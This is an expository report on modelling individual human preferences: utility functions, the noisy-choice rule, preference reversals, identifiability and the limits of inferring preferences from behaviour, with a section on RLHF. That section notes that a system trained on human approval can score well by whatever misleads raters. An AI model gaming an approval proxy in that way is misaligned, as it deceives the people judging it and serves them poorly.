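# Approximate models of a person's preferences: whether exact ones are possible, and when approximate ones can be trusted

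## What a preference model is, and what "exact" and "approximate" mean

A preference model is an account of one person's preferences, precise enough for someone else to work out what the person would choose, or what would be better by the person's own standards. Economists fit such models to purchases and journeys, psychologists to choices in the laboratory, and machine-learning researchers to people's judgements of computer output. Someone who buys a birthday present for a friend also relies on a preference model, though she never writes it down. A written model usually consists of a ranking or a set of numbers that represents what the person wants, and an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour.

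### Preference relations, utility functions, choice rules and domains

A preference relation is one person's ranking of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), preferences are subjective comparative evaluations, which means that they belong to someone and compare one thing with another. "Ana would rather have tea than coffee" reports a preference. "Tea contains less caffeine" doesn't, because it states a fact and not someone's evaluation. "Ana likes tea" doesn't either, because it doesn't compare tea with anything else.

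A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as cocoa, also ranks tea at least as high as cocoa. Everyday rankings are often incomplete, and this often does no harm. For example, a shopper who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

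A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. If Ana ranks tea above coffee above cocoa, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 300, 2 and 1. As long as the numbers record only the order, any change that keeps the order leaves the function the same in substance. More is at stake once they also record how strongly she prefers one drink to another. The usual way to measure strength, which Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, runs through gambles. If Ana is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and cocoa, coffee lies halfway between the two. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 respect that, as do 50, 40 and 30, but 300, 2 and 1 no longer do. The only changes still allowed are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, as in the conversion from Celsius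 to Fahrenheit. (Machine-learning papers usually speak of a "reward function", which for present purposes is a utility function.)

Predicting behaviour from numbers also requires a choice rule, which is an assumption about how preferences produce choices, including mistaken ones. "She takes the best option available" is one choice rule, and "she takes the first option that is good enough" is another. The difference matters when we infer preferences from choices. A guest who orders the second dish on the menu may like it best, or she may have stopped reading there because it was good enough.

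The domain of a model is the set of options and circumstances for which someone uses it or claims it holds. The definition includes circumstances because a person's preference between the same two objects can reverse when circumstances change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. A model that correctly predicts what she buys to keep warm may therefore be useless for predicting what she buys to build a shelter.

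### The noisy-choice rule

The most common choice rule in this literature allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rare. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(option i) = exp(β × utility of i) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all options on offer

The coefficient β, which is zero or positive, expresses how closely the person's choices follow her utilities. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found that the rule is widely used in psychology, economics and artificial intelligence. It is also called Boltzmann rationality, the Luce choice rule, the multinomial logit model and, for choices between two options, the Bradley–Terry model. The economist Daniel McFadden describes in ACCESS Magazine how he built the logit version on the work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

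A tenant is choosing between two flats, A with utility 10 and B with utility 9, and β is 1. The exponential of 10 is about 22,026 and the exponential of 9 is about 8,103, so she picks A with probability 22,026 ÷ (22,026 + 8,103), or 73 per cent, and B with probability 27 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the utilities, so utilities of 2 and 1 would give the same percentages. If β is 2, her chance of picking A rises to 88 per cent. If β is 0, it is 50 per cent, and as β grows without limit, it approaches 100 per cent.

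As Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter*, choice data determine only the product of β and the utilities, not each one separately. A consistent person with weak preferences can therefore make the same choices as an erratic person with strong ones. Because only the product can be estimated, analysts commonly set β to 1 and estimate the rest.

Two derivations explain why the formula uses an exponential rather than some other increasing function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives one, which supposes that the person perceives each utility with a random disturbance and chooses whatever looks best at that moment. If the disturbances follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the exponential formula follows. Jeon and colleagues instead assume only that the person's choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. Among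 all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds the fewest further assumptions, is again the exponential rule. A wider margin means a lower β.

One known defect of the rule is its implication that the odds between two options never depend on what else is on offer. *LESS is More* (2020) repeats an old objection that adding a duplicate of one option therefore distorts the probabilities. If a second flat identical to A comes on the market, the formula lowers the tenant's chance of taking B from 27 to 16 per cent, although she has learned nothing about B and has no new kind of flat to consider. One proposed fix models the person as first choosing an attribute and then choosing an option that has it.

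The more serious defect is that the rule treats every departure from the person's utilities as random noise, while people also err systematically. A tenant who overrates every flat she views in sunshine makes an error that does not average out over many viewings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this treatment of errors and says the rule is still the standard model for learning from human feedback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the more general complaint that noise does not account for all the ways in which people fail to choose well. The rule also does not describe somebody who is still finding out what she likes, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, so a modeller has to add an assumption about learning. A false assumption built into a model, such as that all errors are random, is called misspecification,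 and more data does not remove it.

### Predicting a choice and recovering what a person wants

The rule predicts choices from utilities, and Bayes' theorem lets us infer utilities from choices. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, describes calculating how likely the observed choice would be under each candidate utility function, then weighting the candidates by how plausible they were beforehand. Suppose an estate agent considers only two candidates for the tenant, utilities of 10 and 9 for flats A and B or the reverse, and finds them equally plausible. After seeing the tenant choose A once, the agent should assign the first candidate a probability of 73 per cent. After three independent choices of A, that probability should be 95 per cent.

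People seem to reason about one another in roughly this way. Jern and colleagues had 43 students rank 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy. Turning down four pieces to get a single one is strong evidence, while taking four pieces over one is hardly any. The ranking computed by inverting the rule differed from the students' average ranking by 2.3 places on average.

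Forward use of a model aims to predict what a person will choose, and backward use aims to recover what she wants. These aims are easy to confuse, but they differ in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the basket or go without dessert. She goes without, out of politeness. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. A model in which Erna prefers going without dessert to eating an apple perfectly predicts her behaviour whenever a single apple is left. But it is wrong about her taste in fruit, and a host who relied on it to pack her a lunch would leave out the apple she would have liked.

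Not everybody accepts that the aims differ. Some economists hold that a preference is nothing over and above a pattern in choices. On that view, a model that predicted Erna in every situation, the one with the orange included, would leave nothing further to recover. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and other "mentalists" reply that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. They point out that people have preferences between things they can never choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery. For a practical user the dispute matters less than it might seem, since even a strict behaviourist has data on only some situations and wants to act in others. (Whether a person has one definite utility function to recover is a separate doubt, and the next section deals with it.)

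### Prediction error, recovery error and regret

Each aim has its own measure of failure, and using a model to make decisions adds another. Prediction error is how often, or by how much, a model's predictions differ from what the person chooses or answers. Recovery error is how far the inferred utility function is from the one it is meant to capture. Regret is the value the person loses when somebody picks an option using the model instead of her own preferences.

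Suppose the tenant's true utilities for three flats are 10 for A, 9 for B and 2 for C, and each point is worth 50 euros of monthly rent to her. Two agents have each made a model of her preferences, and each would rent her the flat his model ranks highest.

| | True utilities | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Flat B | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Flat C | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | – | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
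| Average error in utility | – | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Regret with A and B on offer | – | 1 | 0 |
| Regret with all three on offer | – | 1 | 8 |

Model 1 ranks A and B in the wrong order. Its user rents her B, and she loses one point, or 50 euros a month. Model 2 is perfect while only A and B are on the market, so no test on those two flats could reveal a fault. When C appears, its user moves her into the flat she likes least, and she loses eight points, or 400 euros a month.

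Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use a similar case to argue against judging a learned utility function by the behaviour it produces in one setting. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. When A is available, the agent goes there, as the user wants. When A is removed, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

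To fix this, Gleave and colleagues measure recovery error directly. Two utility functions that differ only in zero point and unit lead to the same choices, so the measure must ignore those differences. Their method also removes certain bonuses that cancel out over a sequence of steps, then takes the correlation r between the two functions and converts it into a distance, the square root of (1 − r) ÷ 2, which runs from 0 to 1. A single choice among flats has no sequence of steps, so only the correlation matters. With equal weight on all three flats, Model 1 is at a distance of 0.11 from the truth and Model 2 at 0.97. With weight on A and B alone, Model 2 is at 0 and Model 1 is at 1, the maximum, although the mistake loses the tenant only one point.

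So recovery error can be measured only over a specified set of options, and a large recovery error need not mean a large regret. Under certain conditions a small recovery error does guarantee a small regret, by a theorem covered in the later discussion of trust. A model's coverage is the degree to which the options it is used on resemble those its makers fitted and checked it on. Model 2 had good coverage until C came on the market.

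If the tenant chooses by the noisy rule, even someone who knows her true utilities and always bets on A over B will lose 27 per cent of the bets, so prediction errors alone don't show that a model is wrong. The most we can ask of a model of her choices is that it give the right probabilities. Model 2 fails badly by that standard when all three flats are on offer. It gives C an 84 per cent chance, but she would take C only about once in 4,000 choices.

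Anybody can check a prediction by waiting for the choice, but measuring recovery error or regret requires the true utilities, which nobody has outside textbook examples. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how this affects the training of language models. Developers fit a utility function to human judgements, train a system to score well on it, and then have people judge the results. Because human approval is used both to fit the model and to test it, whatever misleads people in the fitting is likely to mislead them in the test as well. A proxy is a utility function that somebody maximises in place of what the person cares about, and here approval is a proxy for benefit.

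### What a claim of infeasibility has to state

With these terms in hand, the claim that exact modelling of a human being is infeasible turns out to be incomplete. Nobody can assess it before its proponent has stated four things:

- the target, for instance the person's next choice, her ranking of some options, or her utilities over a whole domain;
- the evidence allowed, such as past choices, answers to questions or brain scans;
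- the resources allowed, meaning the number of observations, the time and the computing power;
- the error tolerated, with the measure of error named.

This checklist was made for this report and doesn't come from any of the works cited, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalizes much of it. The paper treats the evidence as a function f of the true utility function R, and the thing one wants to compute as another function g. Unlimited data narrow the candidates down to every R′ with f(R′) = f(R). The evidence is good enough if g is the same for all these candidates, so for many purposes the true utility function can remain unknown.

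Suppose the only evidence about the tenant's preferences among the flats is her choices between A and B, and she chooses without noise. The functions (10, 9, 2) and (10, 9, 12) then produce identical data, however many choices she makes. Her preferences therefore lack identifiability, the property that unlimited data of a given kind would single out one preference model. This doesn't matter when choosing between A and B for her, because every function that fits the data puts A first. It does matter when choosing among all three flats, because the data contain no information about C.

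Changing a single entry on the list can change whether the task is possible. Suppose the target is the exact utilities of all three flats, up to a constant, β is known to be 1, and the evidence is choices between A and B. The agent can't reach this target, however many choices it observes. If the evidence also includes choices between A and C, the task becomes possible with unlimited observations, because the agent can calculate the differences in utility from the choice frequencies. With only a hundred observations, it is impossible. The tenant would take C over A only about once in 3,000 choices, so the agent would very likely see her choose A every time and couldn't tell a gap of eight points from a gap of ten. But if the agent only needs to avoid a regret of more than one point, a hundred observations are plenty, and it doesn't even need to find out whether she prefers A or B.

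Casper and colleagues sort the problems of learning from human feedback into "tractable" and "fundamental" ones. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of learning from human feedback. They include the difficulty of representing an individual's values with a reward function among the fundamental problems. This classification covers only the limits of learning from human feedback, so it leaves open what other kinds of evidence might achieve.

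The next four sections each consider a different obstacle to an exact model. The first is that a person's preferences may be missing or unsettled, and so may not exist in the form an exact model requires. The second section assumes that such preferences exist and that data are unlimited, but restricts the evidence to what people do. The third assumes that the evidence is informative and counts the questions and computing time required. The fourth considers models that affect the person. Using such a model can change the person's preferences, so a utility function that was exact when it was measured may be wrong by the time anyone acts on it.

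## Whether a person has an exact preference to be modelled

The first argument against exact models would apply even to a modeller with unlimited data and computing power, because it concerns the thing to be modelled. It has three premises:

1. An exact model needs a determinate target. For any two options in its domain, there has to be a fact about which one the person prefers, or about her being indifferent.
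2. People's choices don't settle these facts, because the same person chooses differently when somebody changes the form of the question, adds an option or simply asks again.
3. Nothing underneath the choices, in the mind or the brain, settles them either.

Wherever choices shift in this way, then, a model has nothing to match exactly. Almost by definition, an exact model needs a target, and experiments can test whether choices shift, so most of the dispute is about what preferences, if any, underlie those choices.

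The conclusion is about recovering preferences, not predicting choices. A diner with no settled preference between two dishes may still have an exact probability of ordering the first from a given menu on a given evening.

### How choices shift

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). In three experiments, 261 male undergraduates chose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. In every pair, one bet offered the better chance of winning and the other offered the larger prize. Students who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

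Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded the answers of one student whom Lichtenstein interviewed afterwards. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and otherwise he lost 100. On average the bets pay almost the same, 385 and 386 points. He chose B over A all three times, yet he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 points each time for B. If A is worth at least 500 points to him and B only 400, and he would rather have more points than fewer, then he prefers A, which contradicts his choices. He ranked B higher every time he chose and A higher every time he bid, so he doesn't look like someone wavering between two bets he values almost equally.

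Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that a person who sets a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward for the bet's other features. A person who chooses between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize counts for less. They later repeated the experiment in Las Vegas, and their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals both for bets that win money on average and for bets that lose it.

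Adding an option can also reverse a choice. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, describes a diner choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant. She is more or less indifferent, but the eggplant sounds slightly tastier. Then she notices Lanzhou noodles on the menu, which she has always found less tasty than Xi'an noodles. She isn't going to order them, but now that she is looking at all three dishes, she leans towards the Xi'an noodles. The Lanzhou noodles are a decoy, an option that resembles one of the others but is worse. Psychologists have documented this effect in many experiments. The noisy-choice rule can't reproduce it, because the rule keeps the odds between any two options fixed whatever else is available.

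People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked it again. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 undergraduates choose between lotteries and paid them for one choice picked at random. Each of ten pairs came up three times, with other questions in between. Ninety per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one pair. Later the experimenters repeated seven of the pairs three times in a row and told the students beforehand that they would do so, and 71 per cent still switched.

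Almost all the switching occurred on four pairs that the experimenters had designed to have no obvious winner. In one of them, the first lottery offered a 75 per cent chance of 38 tokens and a 25 per cent chance of 77, while the second offered equal chances of 16 and 94 (20 tokens were worth a dollar). When the repetitions were far apart, between 39 and 51 per cent of the students switched on each of these four pairs, and at most 6 per cent switched on each of the other six.

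Over longer periods, stability depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, with data from 579,114 respondents. They estimated each measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things, and 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. It reached 0.91 for reports of smoking. The measures also agreed poorly with one another, so a person who scores as bold on one may well score as cautious on another.

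A reliability of 0.25 does not show that people lack a settled attitude to risk. The figure would also be low if their attitudes were settled and lottery tasks measured them badly, or if people differed little from one another. (Retest scores have another use, as a yardstick for simulated people, which a later section covers.)

### Stable preferences with noise, or preferences made on the spot

A defender of exact models can reply that the preferences are stable and only their expression is noisy. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) builds its case on the finding that people choose less consistently the closer two options are in value to them. Similarly, when people judge which of two lines is longer or which of two lights is brighter, they make more mistakes when the difference is small. Those judgments certainly have a correct answer, so if choices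 between lotteries follow the same pattern, it is natural to suppose that they too are noisy readings of a definite preference.

Agranov and Ortoleva drew a different conclusion from their experiment. Most of the students who switched during the announced repetitions said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge, and differences in expected utility explained little of the switching. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the data and attribute the weak effect of utility to the experiment's design. The hard pairs had very small differences in utility and the easy pairs had large ones, with none in between, so the label "hard" absorbed the effect of utility.

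A new experiment with 57 pairs of lotteries used 20 pairs to estimate each participant's utility function and the other 37 to test it. The differences in estimated utility predicted how often people contradicted themselves. In an analysis of only the seven pairs that the earlier experiment had repeated in a row, the label again accounted for the effect. Participants could also state what mixture of two lotteries they wanted, and these mixtures did not match the proportions in which they chose the lotteries when asked repeatedly. This counts against the idea that people switch in order to carry out a plan to randomize. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) treats the wish to randomize as one cause of switching, alongside changing preferences and mistakes.

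Differences in value can't be the whole explanation, though. Only 6 per cent of the students in the 2015 experiment switched between 17 tokens for certain and a lottery that paid 17 or 18, although the lottery paid just half a token more on average, or two and a half cents. Many who switched on the hard pairs must have valued the two lotteries more than half a token apart. But anyone can see at a glance that the lottery paying 17 or 18 is never worse than the certain 17, so how easily people can compare two options matters too.

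Response times also support the defender. EU Research's *Bringing noise into economic models*, a profile of Alós-Ferrer's work, describes a formal result on when the distribution of a person's response times shows that she prefers one option to another, such as red wine to white. Researchers may be able to use this evidence to find a stable preference even when a person's choices vary.

Constructivists hold instead that people often work out a preference only when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the result. Their best evidence is that reversals between choices and prices run in a predictable direction. Purely random errors would push prices up as often as down, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects overpriced bets with large prizes relative to their choices. Pedroni (2017) reports that people's risk preferences were inconsistent across methods of measurement, whether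 the researchers compared absolute scores, rankings of people or the parameters of a fitted model. This was partly because participants did not use the same strategy throughout.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sketches how a person might construct a preference. She first judges the options by several separate standards, then puts these judgements on a common scale as far as she can, and finally decides. If the common scale depends on the situation, so will the preference. Constructed preferences can still be stable, since a person may construct the same one every time when the question is easy.

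Someone who thinks preferences are stable can also explain the reversals. The student who priced A above B might truly prefer B and have a biased way of setting prices. Or he might have one preference when choosing and another when pricing. Both descriptions fit all his answers, and it isn't obvious what would make one of them correct.

### Two models with the same mathematics

Aronowitz bases an argument on this difficulty, using two ways of describing the diner. She takes the first, which she calls the structural model, from the psychologist Andrew Howes and his colleagues. In their theory, a person has well-behaved utilities but no direct access to them. Instead, the person gets a noisy reading of how good each option is and another of how the options rank against one another, then chooses as well as possible using both.

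An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the decoy effect. Suppose the diner's enjoyment of any dish lies between 0 and 1, and she has no idea where on this scale the Xi'an noodles fall. Her best guess is 0.5, and her guess for the eggplant is 0.55, so she leans towards the eggplant. Then she sees Lanzhou noodles on the longer menu. She has no idea where they fall on the scale either, but she remembers that she likes the Xi'an noodles better. If two values are drawn at random from this scale, the higher one is 0.67 on average. Her estimate for the Xi'an noodles therefore rises to 0.67, and she now leans towards them. She has learned something about her utilities from the decoy, but the utilities themselves have stayed the same.

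The dispositional model adapts an idea of the philosopher Thomas Icard. It keeps the structural model's equations and changes only what "preference" refers to. In the structural model, the diner's preferences are the hidden values that the readings come from, while in the dispositional model they are her tendency to produce such readings. Icard uses the Galton box, a board of evenly spaced pegs through which balls fall into slots, to explain how there can be a tendency with no stored values behind it. The balls pile up in a bell curve, but the curve isn't stored anywhere in the box.

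Both models produce the same choices from the same menus, so nobody can tell them apart by observing her behaviour. (A theorem in the next section shows more generally that any behaviour fits many pairs of preferences and choice rules.) But they have different implications for whether she is rational. In the structural model, her preferences obey the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option never reverses a preference between two others, but what she orders doesn't always reflect those preferences. In the dispositional model, her choices always express her preferences, but those preferences either violate the principle or aren't the kind of thing it applies to.

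The two models also differ on what a cook who wants to make her favourite dish should find out. If the structural model is right, he should look for her hidden ranking and ignore the effect of the menu. If the dispositional model is right, she may have no favourite independent of the menu, and he can only learn how likely she is to order each dish from each menu.

Aronowitz considers three ways of deciding between the models and finds difficulties with all of them:

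- **Ideal decision theory.** The theory's standards concern what an agent would do in each situation, not how she is built. For example, one well-known argument condemns an agent for accepting bets on which she is sure to lose, whatever mechanism led her to accept them. Choosing the model that makes people more rational wouldn't help, because how rational people are is part of what the models are supposed to tell us.
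- **Brain data.** If neuroscientists found a tidy ranking of outcomes stored in the brain, the dispositional model would look needlessly complicated. But the structural model doesn't require storage in any particular format, and nobody has a criterion for when a pattern of neural activity counts as an explicit preference.
- **Simplicity and explanatory power.** If someone's behaviour were extremely erratic, a hidden orderly ranking would explain almost nothing. If it were almost perfectly consistent, talk of tendencies would be superfluous. Human behaviour lies somewhere between these extremes, and psychologists disagree about where.

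This is good but not conclusive support for the premise that nothing beneath the choices settles the matter. Two models may fit all the available evidence even though only one is true, and Aronowitz hopes that new standards, such as efficiency or partial coherence, will make it possible to choose between them. She also notes that the structural model is more natural where further sampling brings a person closer to a stable ranking, and less natural where a complicated bias remains however much the person samples. By that standard, occasional switching between similar lotteries fits a hidden preference fairly well, while the behaviour of the student who priced A above B on all three occasions fits it less well.

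### Preferences as patterns that predict

On a third view, we don't need to find one correct location for preferences. According to Aronowitz, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson can be read as holding that beliefs and intentions emerge only when we interpret behaviour as directed at goals. For Dennett, a preference is a pattern in behaviour, and the pattern is real because people who notice it predict behaviour better than people who don't. A person can have preferences in this sense without a ranking stored in her head.

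In *Goodhart: Endgame* and the posts leading up to it, Charlie Steiner develops a similar view for machines that learn what people value. He calls a preference competent if it belongs to an agent-shaped model that predicts well for its size. An agent-shaped model describes the person as wanting certain things and choosing among her available actions. One possible score for such a model is the number of bits it saves in describing her behaviour, minus the number of bits needed to write the model down.

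Suppose Ana has made 100 choices between one banana and two. Without a model, recording them takes 100 bits. If she took two 95 times, a model that gives her a 95 per cent chance of doing so cuts this to about 29 bits. If the model itself takes 20 bits to write down, the net saving is 51 bits, and her preference for two bananas is highly competent. If she had taken two only half the time, depending on what she had just read about bananas, the same kind of model would save nothing on the choices and add 20 bits.

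On this view a preference is like the ideal gas law, which describes gases well under many conditions and badly under others. Several models of one person may do about equally well while attributing different wants to her, and Steiner argues that even complete knowledge of her brain might not settle which model to choose. He thinks all of them may be acceptable, so we shouldn't treat them as rival guesses about a single true set of values.

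Competence comes in degrees, so nobody has to decide whether a person "really" has a preference before using it. But the modeller does have to choose the period over which to count successful predictions and decide which models are agent-shaped. The second decision is needed because a physicist's description of Ana's body might predict her movements very well without attributing any wants to her. Steiner lists finding agent-shaped models among his unsolved problems.

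How well a desire predicts a person's behaviour is also different from how much it matters to her. A smoker's craving predicts much of what she does, although she may wish to be rid of it, while an ideal she holds dear may predict very little. Steiner proposes taking account of her preferences about how others should interpret her, such as a wish that they treat the craving as an addiction and not as one of her values. A machine would have to infer these preferences from her words and actions too, which makes the procedure circular. Steiner accepts the circularity, but it means that predictive success alone doesn't determine what a person wants.

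### Whether an incomplete ranking escapes the argument

Even if many comparisons are unsettled, others seem perfectly settled. None of the 80 students in the 2015 experiment ever changed their choice between 98 tokens for certain and 103 tokens for certain. A defender of exact models can therefore drop the demand for a complete ranking and model only the settled comparisons, leaving the other pairs unranked. The result would be an exact model of incomplete preferences.

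*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a philosophical reason to expect such gaps. People care about several things that may have no common measure. In one of its examples, a person can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The paper concludes that utility functions can at best approximate human preferences. One of the alternatives it mentions is to represent utilities as intervals instead of single numbers.

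*Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) may have measured such gaps. Subjects compared sure amounts of money with a lottery that paid $20 or nothing with equal chances, and could randomize between the two. According to the Agranov and Ortoleva overview, they wanted on average to randomize for every sure amount between $5.30 and $12. If a person has exactly this range, her answers suggest that she prefers the lottery to $5 and prefers $13 to the lottery. She can't be indifferent between the lottery and both $8 and $9, because then she would have to be indifferent between $8 and $9. An interval from $5.30 to $12 represents all of this without assigning the lottery a single value.

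The evidence is also consistent with complete preferences, however. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that a person with such preferences may randomize if she likes the mixture better than either option by itself. In that case her ranking has no gap, and the mistake is assuming that she evaluates gambles by expected utility.

It is harder to say where the gap begins. The interval replaces one exact number with two, and a person who can't say what the lottery is worth to her is unlikely to have a definite lower limit of $5.30. The modeller can instead leave a wider gap, for instance from $4 to $14, and rank the lottery only against amounts clearly outside it. Every comparison in this incomplete ranking may be correct, though it leaves out some that could have been included.

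Preference reversals show that repetition alone can't identify the core. The student with bets A and B never hesitated, yet a modeller who only watched him choose would put "B over A" in the core, and one who only asked him for prices would put in "A over B". To be safe, the core should contain only comparisons that come out the same under every reasonable way of asking. Its size then depends on which ways count as reasonable, and because measures of risk preference agree so poorly, a long list of them could leave little in the core. Comparisons in which one option is better in every respect should remain, as should many everyday ones, such as a preference for a flat near work over the same flat an hour away.

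The argument therefore shows that no single utility function can capture all of a person's preferences exactly. It doesn't rule out an exact partial ranking over a limited domain, which is often all a user of the model needs.

An adviser still cannot choose freely among options that a person's ranking leaves unranked. Suppose the person whose range runs from $5.30 to $12 has $11, and an adviser exchanges it for the lottery. She prefers neither, so she has no complaint. Before the draw, the adviser exchanges the lottery for $6, and again she prefers neither. But she now has $5 less than she started with, and she definitely prefers $11 to $6. An adviser who relies on an incomplete ranking therefore has to compare each new option with what the person has already given up.

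## Whether behaviour can reveal preferences

The second argument against exact models is that an observer couldn't work out a person's utilities from her behaviour, even if she had a complete ranking with exact utilities and the observer could watch everything she ever did. Her behaviour depends on two unknowns, what she wants and how she gets from wants to actions, and the observer sees only their joint result.

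If the observer knows the choice rule, little remains uncertain about the person's preferences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar about people who make a sequence of choices by the noisy rule. Any two utility functions that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by the self-cancelling bonuses that Gleave and colleagues remove before comparing two functions. The problem is much harder when the observer doesn't know the choice rule either.

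### Four accounts of the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) assumes an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer's task is to split this behaviour into a utility function and a choice rule. The two are compatible with the behaviour if applying the rule to the utilities produces exactly that behaviour.

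For any behaviour and any utility function, some choice rule makes the two compatible. The proof is to choose a rule that produces the observed behaviour whatever the utilities are. Such a rule may be psychologically absurd, but no observation counts against it.

Suppose Ana's life consists of three situations. She drinks coffee at breakfast and tea at four o'clock, and at eleven at night she watches another episode of a series instead of going to bed. Here are four accounts of her:

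| Account | Breakfast | Four o'clock | Eleven at night | Choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | coffee 1, tea 0 | coffee 0, tea 1 | bed 0, episode 1 | Takes the option with the highest utility |
| Minimiser | coffee −1, tea 0 | coffee 0, tea −1 | bed 0, episode −1 | Takes the option with the lowest utility |
| Indifferent agent | coffee 0, tea 0 | coffee 0, tea 0 | bed 0, episode 0 | Takes coffee, then tea, then the episode, whatever the utilities |
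| A friend's account | coffee 1, tea 0 | coffee 0, tea 1 | bed 1, episode 0 | Takes the option with the highest utility, but can't stop watching late at night |

All four predict her behaviour perfectly. The maximiser assigns utility 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The minimiser reverses the signs of those utilities and picks the option with the lowest. The indifferent agent assigns zero to every option, and its choice rule copies her behaviour. These constructions work for any number of situations, so a longer table would not help identify her preferences. In the flat-hunting example, by contrast, choices between A and C supplied the missing information because the estate agent knew the tenant's choice rule.

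Each account implies a different way to help her. A helper who controls the television should leave it on if Ana is the maximiser and switch it off if her friend is right. If she is the minimiser, the helper should switch it off and bring her tea at breakfast. If she is the indifferent agent, it doesn't matter what the helper does.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on how badly a helper could do. Whatever strategy the helper follows, its expected regret in the worst case is at least half the maximum. Suppose utilities run from −1 to 1 and the helper chooses once between two options. If it always picks the first, that option may have utility −1 and the second 1, so Ana loses 2, the largest possible regret. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average in the worst case. The same bound holds for long sequences of choices. Watching Ana doesn't rule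 out the bad cases, because every utility function is compatible with her behaviour.

Nobody seriously thinks that Ana is a minimiser, but the same problem arises with less far-fetched explanations of behaviour. In the discussion under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, a commenter describes someone who drinks a lot of coffee. She may want it, or she may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. The commenter then applies the same reasoning to heroin. A person who tried it would probably behave as if she wanted more, so a machine could infer that she already wants heroin and that her failure to try it is a mistake.

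*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) offers another explanation for choices that look inconsistent, which is that a person's ranking may have gaps. Someone who has to choose repeatedly between options she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An observer who assumes that her ranking is complete will conclude that she makes random errors, although she is fully rational.

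### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this works better in physics than in the study of preferences. A theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts is needlessly complicated, but an engineer who used it would build the same satellites. Two utility functions that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite actions, so it matters whether the simplest one is true.

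Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. This length depends on the programming language, so they need an assumption about it. They consider four ways to convert a pair. Three turn it into the maximiser, the minimiser or the indifferent agent with the same behaviour, and the fourth reverses the signs of both the utilities and the rule. A language is "c-reasonable" if none of these conversions lengthens the shortest description of any pair by more than c bits, and reasonable if c is intuitively small.

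Given such a language, the proof starts with the shortest pair compatible with Ana's behaviour. A program can generate this pair, apply its rule to its utilities to obtain her behaviour, and repackage the behaviour as a maximiser, adding at most c bits. The same is true for the minimiser and the indifferent agent, so all three are at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. The friend's account is also within c bits of its mirror image, in which Ana wants the opposite of everything her friend thinks she wants.

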